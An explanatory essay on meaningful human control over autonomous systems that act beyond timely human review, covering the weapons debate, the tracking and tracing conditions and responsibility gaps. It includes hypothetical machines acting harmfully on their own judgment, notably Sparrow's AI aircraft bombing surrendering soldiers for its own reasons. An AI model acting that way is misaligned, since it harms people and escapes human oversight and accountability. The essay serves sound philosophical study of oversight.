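# Meaningful human control when no human can review an autonomous system's actions in time

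## What meaningful human control is, and when review comes too late

Meaningful human control is enough human control over a machine for people to remain morally responsible for what it does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase in 2013, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, medicine and artificial intelligence (AI) in general. They agree far more on its purpose than on what it requires. Some hold that a person must watch the machine at work and be able to stop it. Others think people can decide enough in advance to keep meaningful control while nobody is watching.

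The disagreement becomes pressing when human supervision cannot affect what a machine does because it acts too fast, its communication link is down, or it is too far away. People may have some control over such a machine, but not at the moment it acts. If it causes harm, it is unclear who should be held responsible, or whether anyone can be.

An autonomous system is one that can act without further input from an operator once it is activated. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once it is activated. Neither definition requires AI, and *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) counts fully mechanical weapons as well. Autonomy can also be partial. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives the examples of a precision-guided munition, which moves and triggers itself but does not do its own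 targeting, and the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, which finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire by itself.

### A phrase from the debate on weapons

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier his ministry had published a doctrine note describing an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be "entirely legal".

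Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with the law of weapons, set the two statements side by side in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that the minister had promised very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for the most independent weapon, so requiring only "human control" excludes nothing. The organisation therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over "individual attacks". Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why each target was suggested. An operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. On this view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for "specific timely consideration".

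Wood credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, and complains that its inventors gave only a passing idea of what it required. In November 2013, Article 36 did ask diplomats in Geneva, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, proposed an early and strict standard under which a commander would have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that hardly any weapon has ever met this standard. Nobody can call back a thrown stone, and armies have attacked without a live view of the target since the catapult. They proposed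 a looser standard under which people make informed and conscious decisions, have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and are trained to use a weapon that has been tested.

The stone example shows that control does not always require a way to abort. It is less useful for a machine that picks its target after release, because the thrower at least chose what to aim at. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) still uses the strict reading, defining meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention" over what the system does. If that is right, a machine beyond anyone's reach cannot be under meaningful human control, however carefully people prepare it. Wood calls definitions with this effect "bans in disguise".

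The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread well beyond weapons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies it to drivers of partly automated cars, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies it to swarms of robots in crisis management. Wood also finds it in medicine. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, where much of the debate took place, now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". People want different things from control in different fields. With cars, much of the hoped-for benefit comes from removing the human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh compared two American departments and found that the Department of Defense asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while the Department of Transportation had stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver.

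*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes three levels of control for AI in general, depending on risk: full autonomy for low-risk routine work, human supervision for moderate risks, and, for high-risk operations, a machine that only advises while a person decides. The last level assumes that the person has time to decide.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the human's position in terms of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The British government says its Reaper drones work this way, using no weapon without the crew's command. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons of this sort, which shoot at incoming missiles and rockets when an attack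 may leave too little time for a person to respond. With the human *off* the loop, nobody can approve or override the system's actions after its release.

These labels describe how an arrangement is meant to work. Suppose the operator of a defensive gun has an override switch, but the gun fires before she has made sense of her display. She is on the loop by design, but she effectively had no more control over that shot than if she had been off it.

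### When a review is in time

A review is timely if a human receives the information, judges it and can still change the outcome before it is fixed. The last part matters as much as the other two. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats the power to review and the power to intervene as inseparable, and someone who can only look on as a harm unfolds is a spectator. The definition comes down to an inequality:

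*time to receive the information + time to judge it + time for the command to arrive < time until the outcome is fixed*

Nuclear safety has used a similar idea for years. In a 2006 draft of *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered what plant workers can do by hand during a fire. It separated diagnosis time, in which the operator works out that something needs doing and decides to do it, from implementation time, which includes fetching equipment, walking to the valve and checking that the action worked. Under later NRC guidance, if the two together exceed the time available, analysts must set the probability of human error at 1.0, which means treating the operator as certain to fail, however skilled he is. They must also use 1.0 when the fire has destroyed every cue that would have prompted the action,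 so having enough time is necessary but not sufficient.

The 2006 draft also distinguishes a *feasible* action from a *reliable* one. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. Showing that it is reliable requires different crews to succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions. An override that worked once in a demonstration has therefore been shown only to be feasible.

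It also matters when the available time starts. The NRC draft counts it from the moment the operator gets a cue. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts it from the event itself, which includes the wait for the cue. The two measures may nearly agree inside one building, but only the second works when the cue has to cross a planetary distance, and the inequality uses that one.

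The inequality can fail in three ways:

- **Fast action.** A rocket fired at a base from close by may land before anyone there has worked out what the radar is showing.
- **A cut link.** A robot submarine under thick ice has no radio contact with its ship, so the crew may learn of a fault only when the vehicle comes back, if it does.
- **Long distance.** A lander can be on the surface of Mars, intact or wrecked, before the first signal of its descent reaches Earth.

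When the action is fast, the judgment itself takes too long, though a better display or a better-trained operator may save some time. When the link is cut, neither information nor commands can get through until the outage ends. When the system is far away, training cannot shorten the signal delay. If a signal takes ten minutes each way, even a reviewer who judges instantly cannot change an outcome that is settled within twenty minutes.

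Designers can sometimes allow more time for review by postponing the moment when the outcome is fixed. A rover that meets something unexpected can often stop and wait, though a lander in mid-descent cannot. Stopping is an example of fallback behaviour, which is what a system is designed to do by itself when it meets a fault or gets no answer from a human.

Some AI systems raise a related problem that the inequality does not capture. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a software agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Review is possible here, unlike in the lander's case, but if she approved every reply before it went out, she would gain nothing by delegating. Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise part of their oversight before the system acts, by fixing its rules and the conditions under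 which it must hand a matter back to them. When review is impossible, people can exercise oversight only before they release the system.

### The person who presses the button

A system can satisfy the inequality without anyone being in control of it. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room with instructions to press a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person is present, acts deliberately and could choose not to press, but knows nothing about the target, the surroundings or the consequences, and so would press the button even if the target were a school.

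A person can be in control of an attack even when she must decide quickly and relies on machines for information about the target. In Horowitz and Scharre's other example, a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds, and everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. They still count her as being in control because she combines the readings with what she knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful and appropriate. Unlike the button-presser, who responds to the bulb, she bases her decision on the facts of the case.

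Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Governments that disagree on most other issues accept the basic point. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the UN talks, which preferred the word "judgment" to "control" because an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little judgment.

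Real cases may come close to the light bulb. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and another 2024 account, describes officers who approved a targeting system's output in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. The report is second-hand, but it shows a problem with the middle term of the inequality, the time to judge. An organisation can always make a review "timely" by shortening that time until reviewers can only react by reflex, so the term has to stand for the time an actual judgement takes.

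### Responsible in which sense?

Responsibility for a harm can mean at least three things. *Causal* responsibility means that someone's act or omission helped bring about the harm. *Moral* responsibility means that it is fair to blame the person, or at least to demand an answer from them. *Legal* responsibility is whatever responsibility a legal system assigns to them, and it varies by branch of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that tort and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

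The three kinds of responsibility differ in the button-presser's case. He is causally responsible for every shot. He has little moral responsibility for a particular death he could not have foreseen, though he may deserve blame for taking such a job. A court could struggle to convict him of a crime and yet, under a suitable law, order his employer to pay damages.

Most theories of moral responsibility set two conditions. The *control* condition is that the person's own conduct made the difference, through a capacity to respond to reasons for and against. The *knowledge* condition is that the person understood well enough what they were doing and what might follow. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had been given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than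 those who had been given one. The experiment measured participants' sense of responsibility, which does not settle who was responsible, but that sense followed the same two conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, require both of an overseer, who must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough causal influence to carry it out. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

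A reviewer who is in time meets both conditions at once, because she knows what the machine is about to do and can stop it. Without her, nobody meets both. The designers and the commander had control before release but did not know the circumstances that the machine would meet, while the people who read the logs afterwards know those circumstances but can change nothing. Theories of meaningful human control differ mainly on whether the control and general knowledge that the designers and the commander had are enough. In one influential account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose judging control by whether the system responds to the relevant human reasons and whether its results trace back to someone who understood it.

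A responsibility gap arises when someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but nobody had enough control and knowledge to be responsible for it. Horowitz and Scharre, who call this an "accountability gap", give the standard military example. A weapon that normally obeys the laws of war malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People developed, tested, manufactured and deployed it, but none of them chose that target.

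A death by lightning doesn't create a responsibility gap, because nobody ought to answer for it. A crash whose culprit investigators fail to find doesn't create one either, because the responsible person exists and only the proof is missing. A law that makes the manufacturer pay regardless of fault can settle who compensates the victims while leaving open whether anyone deserves blame. Philosophers dispute whether autonomous systems create responsibility gaps at all.

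## Control without presence: the tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that decisions people make about a machine beforehand can be enough for meaningful human control, even if those people are far away when it acts and cannot review its actions in time. Critics of autonomous weapons, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, had argued instead that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

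The first condition, *tracking*, is that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The second, *tracing*, is that its results can be linked back to someone who understood the machine. Both come from the philosophy of free will.

### From free will to machines

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry. Incompatibilists say they cannot. Some incompatibilists, the libertarians, believe people have a special power to decide independently of such causes. Others, the free will sceptics, believe nobody has this power, so nobody is responsible for anything. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action even if it has ordinary causes.

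Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism without claiming to settle the debate over it. If responsibility required a special human power behind every decision, handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility for it. If sceptics about responsibility are right, autonomous weapons raise no special problem, because nobody was responsible for the older weapons either. Compatibilism at least lets us ask which kinds of delegation preserve responsibility. Early compatibilists, such as Hobbes and Hume, required only that an action come from the person's own desires and not from force. Modern compatibilists require a capacity for rational control, because someone with a serious mental disorder may act on his own desires without being responsible.

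John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential modern version in 1998. On their theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has *guidance control* over it. Guidance control requires that the "mechanism" behind the action, meaning the process that led her to act, be her own and be moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it.

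An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and accept that he ought to go out, but be unable to. He lacks guidance control because he cannot act on a reason he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there. To make a mechanism her own, a person must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to her because of it, and she must have good evidence for both. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has done this, and cannot excuse the outcome by saying that the coin decided it.

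Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on theories that extend the mind to the tools it uses. They treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, even though it is outside their heads. This lets them apply Fischer and Ravizza's criteria for an individual's control to the people and the machine together.

### Tracking

To say exactly what "responding" means, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a tennis final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. You fetch a coffee, come back to see him serving for the match, and switch off. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which he also won. He later wins the real match too. Your belief that he is the champion is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.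 Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the truth in circumstances that did not occur:

*If P were false, the person would not believe P.*

*If P were true, the person would believe P.*

These are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if a condition held. The ordinary "if–then" of logic would not work here because it makes "if no children are present, the system reports none" true whenever children *are* present, regardless of what the system would have reported in their absence.

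A soldier may rely on a system to learn whether children are present at a target. The system tracks the facts if it would report children when they are there and would not when they aren't. It must also track people's reasons, which means it would act differently if the relevant moral reasons were different.

Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that is trained to tell wolves from huskies and classifies every new picture correctly. It has learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A perfect record is therefore not enough for tracking, because the test pictures may not have included any huskies in snow or wolves without it.

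A probabilistic system can meet the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons reliably enough for its purpose, and someone has to decide how reliable that is. These reasons must be human, but they can be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. For example, a driverless car should follow society's traffic rules even if its passenger disagrees with them.

### Tracing

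A drunk driver who causes an accident may be too drunk to respond to any reason. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. This idea does not depend on compatibilism, since a libertarian can accept it by saying that the driver chose freely when she ordered the drink.

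When a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to people other than its user. Pilots normally defer to an airliner's collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should therefore check before flying, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If he checked properly but the system was badly designed, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who also have a duty to build a system he can check.

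The tracing condition requires at least one person who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will handle the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, which leaves a responsibility gap.

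The comparison with the drunk driver is limited because she had already done something wrong before the accident, whereas a person who releases a machine may have done nothing wrong. Tracing the outcome to that person shows who should answer for it, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

### A survey robot on its own for a day

Imagine a robot that takes soil cores in a remote valley for a team of geologists. Hills block its radio from the morning it leaves until it returns a day later. Before releasing it, the team marks a boundary on its map and programs it to stay 50 metres away from people and nesting birds.

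The robot can respond to the reasons that the team has turned into rules if its sensors detect the relevant facts. It detours around a nest, and it would drive straight on if the nest were not there. But suppose that all the nests in its trials lay on gravel, and its detector learned to detect gravel instead of nests. Like the wolf classifier, the robot would pass every trial, but it would drive over a nest in the grass.

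Some reasons apply to a series of actions but not to any one of them. Baum and colleagues imagine a software agent that handles a researcher's correspondence. Such an agent may decline each meeting for a reason that is good in that case, and the researcher may later find that most of the people it turned away were her own students. The robot could likewise destroy a patch of rare moss by taking forty cores from it, each within the rules.

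The robot also cannot respond to anything that changes at base. If the landowner withdraws permission at noon, the team has a reason to stop, but the robot carries on. If tracking requires a machine to respond to people's reasons as they are *now*, every machine without a communication link fails, and the account ends up demanding a live operator, which is the demand it was meant to replace. It makes more sense to judge tracking by the reasons people had when they released the robot. If the landowner had refused the day before, the team would have changed the boundary and the robot would have stayed out.

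An unforeseen emergency is harder. In the afternoon the robot comes across a walker with a broken leg. Its rule keeps it 50 metres from people, so it drives around her and takes the next core. If it had gone back towards the ridge until its radio worked, the team could have sent help that day.

It is unclear whether tracking failed or only the team's foresight did. The tracking condition requires a response to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", and the woman's injury was plainly one. The robot would have done the same if she had been unhurt. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking only on "a sufficient number of occasions", not a response to every reason, and a sensible person sometimes overlooks things too.

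However, the robot would have driven around every injured person in the valley, while a human field assistant would have stopped without being told. Baum and colleagues point out that people who delegate to other people rely on shared training and conversation to convey most of what they care about. With a machine, they have to make their reasons explicit in advance. So the two failures are hard to separate in the robot's case, because the robot had no way to respond to an injury that the team had not foreseen.

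The team could have prepared for surprises without predicting a broken leg. Baum and colleagues want people to decide in advance when a system should hand back control, including when it meets something new or is highly uncertain. The robot has nobody to hand control to, but it could return to the ridge when it detects something unlike anything in its trials. This rule would also make it return for many harmless rocks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest changing the surroundings, such as giving driverless cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. The geologists could wait for a season when the valley is closed to walkers.

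Baum and colleagues hold that the team leader's responsibility depends on whether her instructions covered what her role required her to protect and whether her checks matched the risks, even if she did not foresee this particular harm. In any case, she is *answerable* to the walker, which means that she owes the walker an explanation and a justification, whether or not she is also to blame.

### The verdict on autonomous weapons

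In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robotic weapons of the time would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. Such weapons could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires about necessity, proportionality and the distinction between civilians and combatants. They also could not adjust to morally relevant details, such as whether a civilian seems to be taking part in armed resistance.

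They doubted that commanders would meet the tracing condition either. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, had listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. An official procedure that tells commanders to assess all this does not ensure that they can. The authors still left open the possibility that future weapons could meet both conditions, given better technology and institutions and suitably limited missions.

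One of their examples is hard to reconcile with this verdict. A commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the law of war. They say that both conditions are satisfied because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. The same weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control when a criminal uses it but not when a conscientious officer does. They accept that control does not guarantee good behaviour. But if a commander's bad reasons are enough for tracking, it is unclear why a weapon's inability to follow the law should count against it.

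### The thermostat objection

Wood objects that people control many things that track no moral reasons. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and it keeps the room at that temperature. If a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and a cold room could make him ill, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat does not respond to that reason, but Wood still controls it.

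To answer the objection that a thermostat is merely automatic, Wood imagines a smarter one that senses how warm he feels and learns to adjust the room to suit him. He wears a thick sweater on the day his colleague visits, so the thermostat cools the room. He can change the setting only early in the morning, and he forgot about his colleague. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under meaningful human control and that he has failed in his duty. Similarly, he thinks someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the weapon but uses that control negligently. He adds that international law does not require a weapon to track reasons.

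A defender can answer that tracking applies to the person and the device together. A thermostat responds to moral reasons only in combination with an owner who can turn it up. This answer covers the simple thermostat, and also the smart one if the defender looks at the moment when the owner set it. Guidance control requires a capacity to respond to reasons, and a forgetful man has that capacity even on a day when he fails to use it.

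This reply also applies to weapons. A commander who could have thought about the law before launch had the capacity to respond to it, so the defender can no longer condemn a weapon just because it cannot reason about proportionality. The defender has to show that the commander could not have anticipated enough of what the weapon would encounter. That may well be true on a crowded battlefield, but it depends on the mission as well as the weapon.

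The defender could instead accept that the blind shooter lacks meaningful control. Wood thinks this would be absurd, because wind also moves bullets and nobody thinks wind destroys control. But a marksman can allow for the wind, so where her bullets land still depends largely on her reasons, while no reason affects where the blind shooter's bullets land. If control comes in degrees, the defender can treat these cases differently.

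Wood's argument about responsibility is stronger. The forgetful host and the blind shooter are both to blame for what happens, however poorly the thermostat or the bullets tracked anything, so tracking cannot be necessary for responsibility. It may still be necessary for preventing the harm, which people also want from control. Wood also argues that limits set before release can provide control over weapons that no one can recall.

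### Whose reasons, and which kind

Part of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "reasons" that Herman Veluwenkamp identified in 2022. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts for or against the action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If the geologists want cores from a meadow they believe is empty, they have a motivating reason to drill there, but if it is actually full of nests, they also have a normative reason not to.

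Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict acts on her motivating reasons all the time, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. On this view, the robot in the case of the injured walker failed at tracking, because her broken leg was a normative reason to turn back even though nobody had foreseen it. The team could say that the robot had done everything asked of it only if tracking concerned motivating reasons.

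On the normative reading, the unlawful attack was outside meaningful human control because the weapon tracked the commander's motives but not the lives and laws that counted against the attack. The commander was still obviously responsible for it.

Veluwenkamp raises a further problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If the birds' suffering is a reason for everybody to spare the nests, a robot that avoids the nests responds to the reasons of the engineer, the team leader and any passer-by, so no one can tell from its behaviour which of them is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp suggests that one could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, return to motivating reasons, or leave responsibility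 entirely to the tracing condition, and he prefers the last option.

Baum and colleagues try to keep tracking relevant to responsibility by tying reasons to roles. A researcher must protect her institute's confidential work because she is a member of it, so the reason is specifically hers, even if it rests on something that concerns everyone. This works for the geologists' duties under their permit, but less well for the injured walker, whom anyone would have reason to help, whatever their role. Veluwenkamp offers a simpler solution for that case, which uses tracking to judge whether the robot behaved acceptably and tracing to determine who has to answer for it.

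### Four properties for engineers

An engineer cannot work out from either condition what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties that a system should have. The first extends the operational design domain, a car industry term for the conditions in which an automated car can work, by adding a moral part, the conditions in which the system *ought* to work. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but it ought not to be.

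| Property | What it requires | The survey robot during its day alone |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | People define where the system can and ought to work, and it stays within those limits | Achievable: the team sets the boundary, season and rules before release |
| Compatible representations | Humans and machine have matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | Achievable at release, but neither side can update the other afterwards |
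| Ability and authority | People can influence the system well enough to act on their responsibility | Missing while the robot is out of contact |
| Explicit links | People know their responsibility when they decide, and others can later find the decisions behind an outcome | Achievable with good records, though the robot's log arrives a day late |

The third property relies on an ordering from earlier work on human–machine systems:

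*ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility*

Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. A driver who has the legal right to take the wheel but doesn't know what the car is doing has the authority to drive but not the ability.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and say that a system completely lacking one is not under meaningful human control. They also want people to be able to influence the system "throughout its operation". Taken literally, this requirement puts the robot outside meaningful human control as soon as it loses contact, which is stricter than the philosophical account they start from. A looser reading fits that account better. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count designers and managers among the responsible people, and they allow a system to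 move to a fallback state by itself. On this reading, the team leader would be responsible for the rules she set, and the operator on duty would not be responsible for events he could neither see nor change.

The group developed the four properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software, but the evidence for them is still thin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the rule about ability and authority to software agents, but acknowledges that no strong evidence supports the practice. It also mentions a project that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driving automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Both methods need a person at the wheel, so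 neither transfers easily to a robot that nobody can reach.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to scientists who use machine learning, which is closer to the geologists' situation. It requires at least one of the scientists to be able to trace how the system works by the standards of their discipline. The geologists would need to know why the robot took a core in one place and not in another. Otherwise they could mistake a gap in the cores, caused by the robot's detours around nests, for a feature of the valley.

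## Who can be responsible: two imagined machines and the replies

Tracing an outcome back to the people behind a machine helps only if one of them can properly be held responsible for it. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow each imagined a machine for which, they argue, no such person exists. Matthias described a Mars rover that learns from experience, and Sparrow a weapon that kills surrendering soldiers. Much of the later work on responsibility gaps responds to one or both examples.

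### A rover falls into a hole

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. An operator can learn from the manual what a device will do in normal use, which gives him control over it and makes him responsible for the results. He is responsible if he burns down his house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles do not normally explode.

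Matthias then tells the story of a Mars vehicle twice. In the first version, a NASA technician steers it from Earth during a sandstorm. Visibility is bad, and radio signals take 20 minutes to travel between the planets. The vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Matthias does not hold the technician responsible. He asks who is, and answers, "In fact, nobody." Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost, for example through taxes.

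In the second version, the vehicle avoids obstacles by itself, as NASA's Pathfinder rover did, but it also learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the ground and an estimate of how easy the crossing was. When it meets similar-looking ground later, it predicts the difficulty and may choose another route. It again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was appropriate, since similar ground usually looks similar, and that he implemented it correctly. The vehicle's decision also depended on information it had gathered on Mars, which nobody had programmed into it.

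Nobody is responsible in either version, but Matthias sees a responsibility gap only where the vehicle learns. The rover example gives little support for this distinction. If nobody needs to answer for a vehicle lost because of dust and delay, it is unclear why somebody must answer for one lost because of a reasonable mistake about the ground.

His example of a robot pet is more convincing because someone is hurt. An advanced version of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Someone ought to answer for that injury, but the manufacturer and the parents who switched the robot on may both have been unable to foresee what it would learn.

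Matthias thinks designers lose control in stages. A conventional programmer can read every line of a program, but someone who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must allow them. If the machine also works far away, its designer may learn of a fault long after it happens.

Supervision does not always solve the problem. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where there is no experienced pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. The same is true of a rover that steers itself because it is too far from Earth for people to steer it. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, so he wants moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

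### A weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares its title with Article 36's later report, imagines an aircraft directed by sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that this was not a targeting error. The machine knew the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should charge here, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

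1. People may use a weapon in war only if they can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commander who ordered the weapon's use, and the machine.
3. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control.
4. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because her orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
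5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So there is nobody whom people can justly hold responsible.
7. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow bases premise 1 on respect for the enemy. He says we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. He also says their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

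He compares the machine to a child who has left home, and its programmers to parents who are no longer responsible for what the child does. The makers may also have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case the buyers accepted that risk.

The commander is harder to excuse. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow concedes that the same may be true of a commander who deploys a weapon that is "autonomous" only in the sense that people cannot always predict what it will do. He thinks the comparison fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, based on something like beliefs and desires it has formed itself. He did not think any weapon in 2007 was like this.

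Sparrow's argument applies to fewer machines than Matthias's. Matthias thinks a machine creates a responsibility gap when people can no longer predict or control what it does, so a rover with an unusual memory of the terrain could create one. By Sparrow's standard, this rover would be closer to an artillery shell, and the people who sent it would still be responsible for what it did.

Sparrow compares the weapon with child soldiers, who make real choices but lack the moral understanding to be fully responsible for them. He says their commanders do not control them, so civilians may die without anyone being responsible. This is hard to accept as it stands, because recruiting young children to fight is a war crime, and few people would excuse a warlord because the children picked their own victims. Sparrow could reply that the warlord is guilty of recruiting them but not of each killing. If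 so, an officer might likewise be responsible for releasing a weapon but not for each death it causes.

Sparrow acknowledges that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop the requirement, because decisions will have to be made faster than a person can make them and because an enemy can attack the communication link.

### Could the machine be responsible?

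Sparrow considers whether we could punish a machine by docking its wages, imprisoning it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be a punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. If we later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer achieve the army's aim of fighting without risking its soldiers' lives. Nobody has shown that any present system can suffer in this sense.

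Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a much lower standard in 2004. They counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. If its actions can cause moral good or harm, they considered it *accountable* for those actions as their source, even if it has no feelings or intentions and so is not *responsible* for them. People can respond by monitoring, modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

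Many present systems meet these criteria, and so does Matthias's learning rover. But this kind of accountability does little for the families in Sparrow's case, who want someone to justify the attack. Deleting the software would not give them that. Premise 5 is still true if "responsible" means deserving blame.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets a standard between these two. He proposes three conditions that make an agent fit to be responsible:

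- **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and it responds appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet all three conditions, so he rejects premise 5 for some possible machines. In 2021 he thought existing systems fell short, mainly because they pursued goals without judging those goals morally. Language models can now discuss whether an action is right and offer reasons for what they did. This brings them closer to meeting the first condition, but people disagree about whether such a system acts *because of* the reasons it gives.

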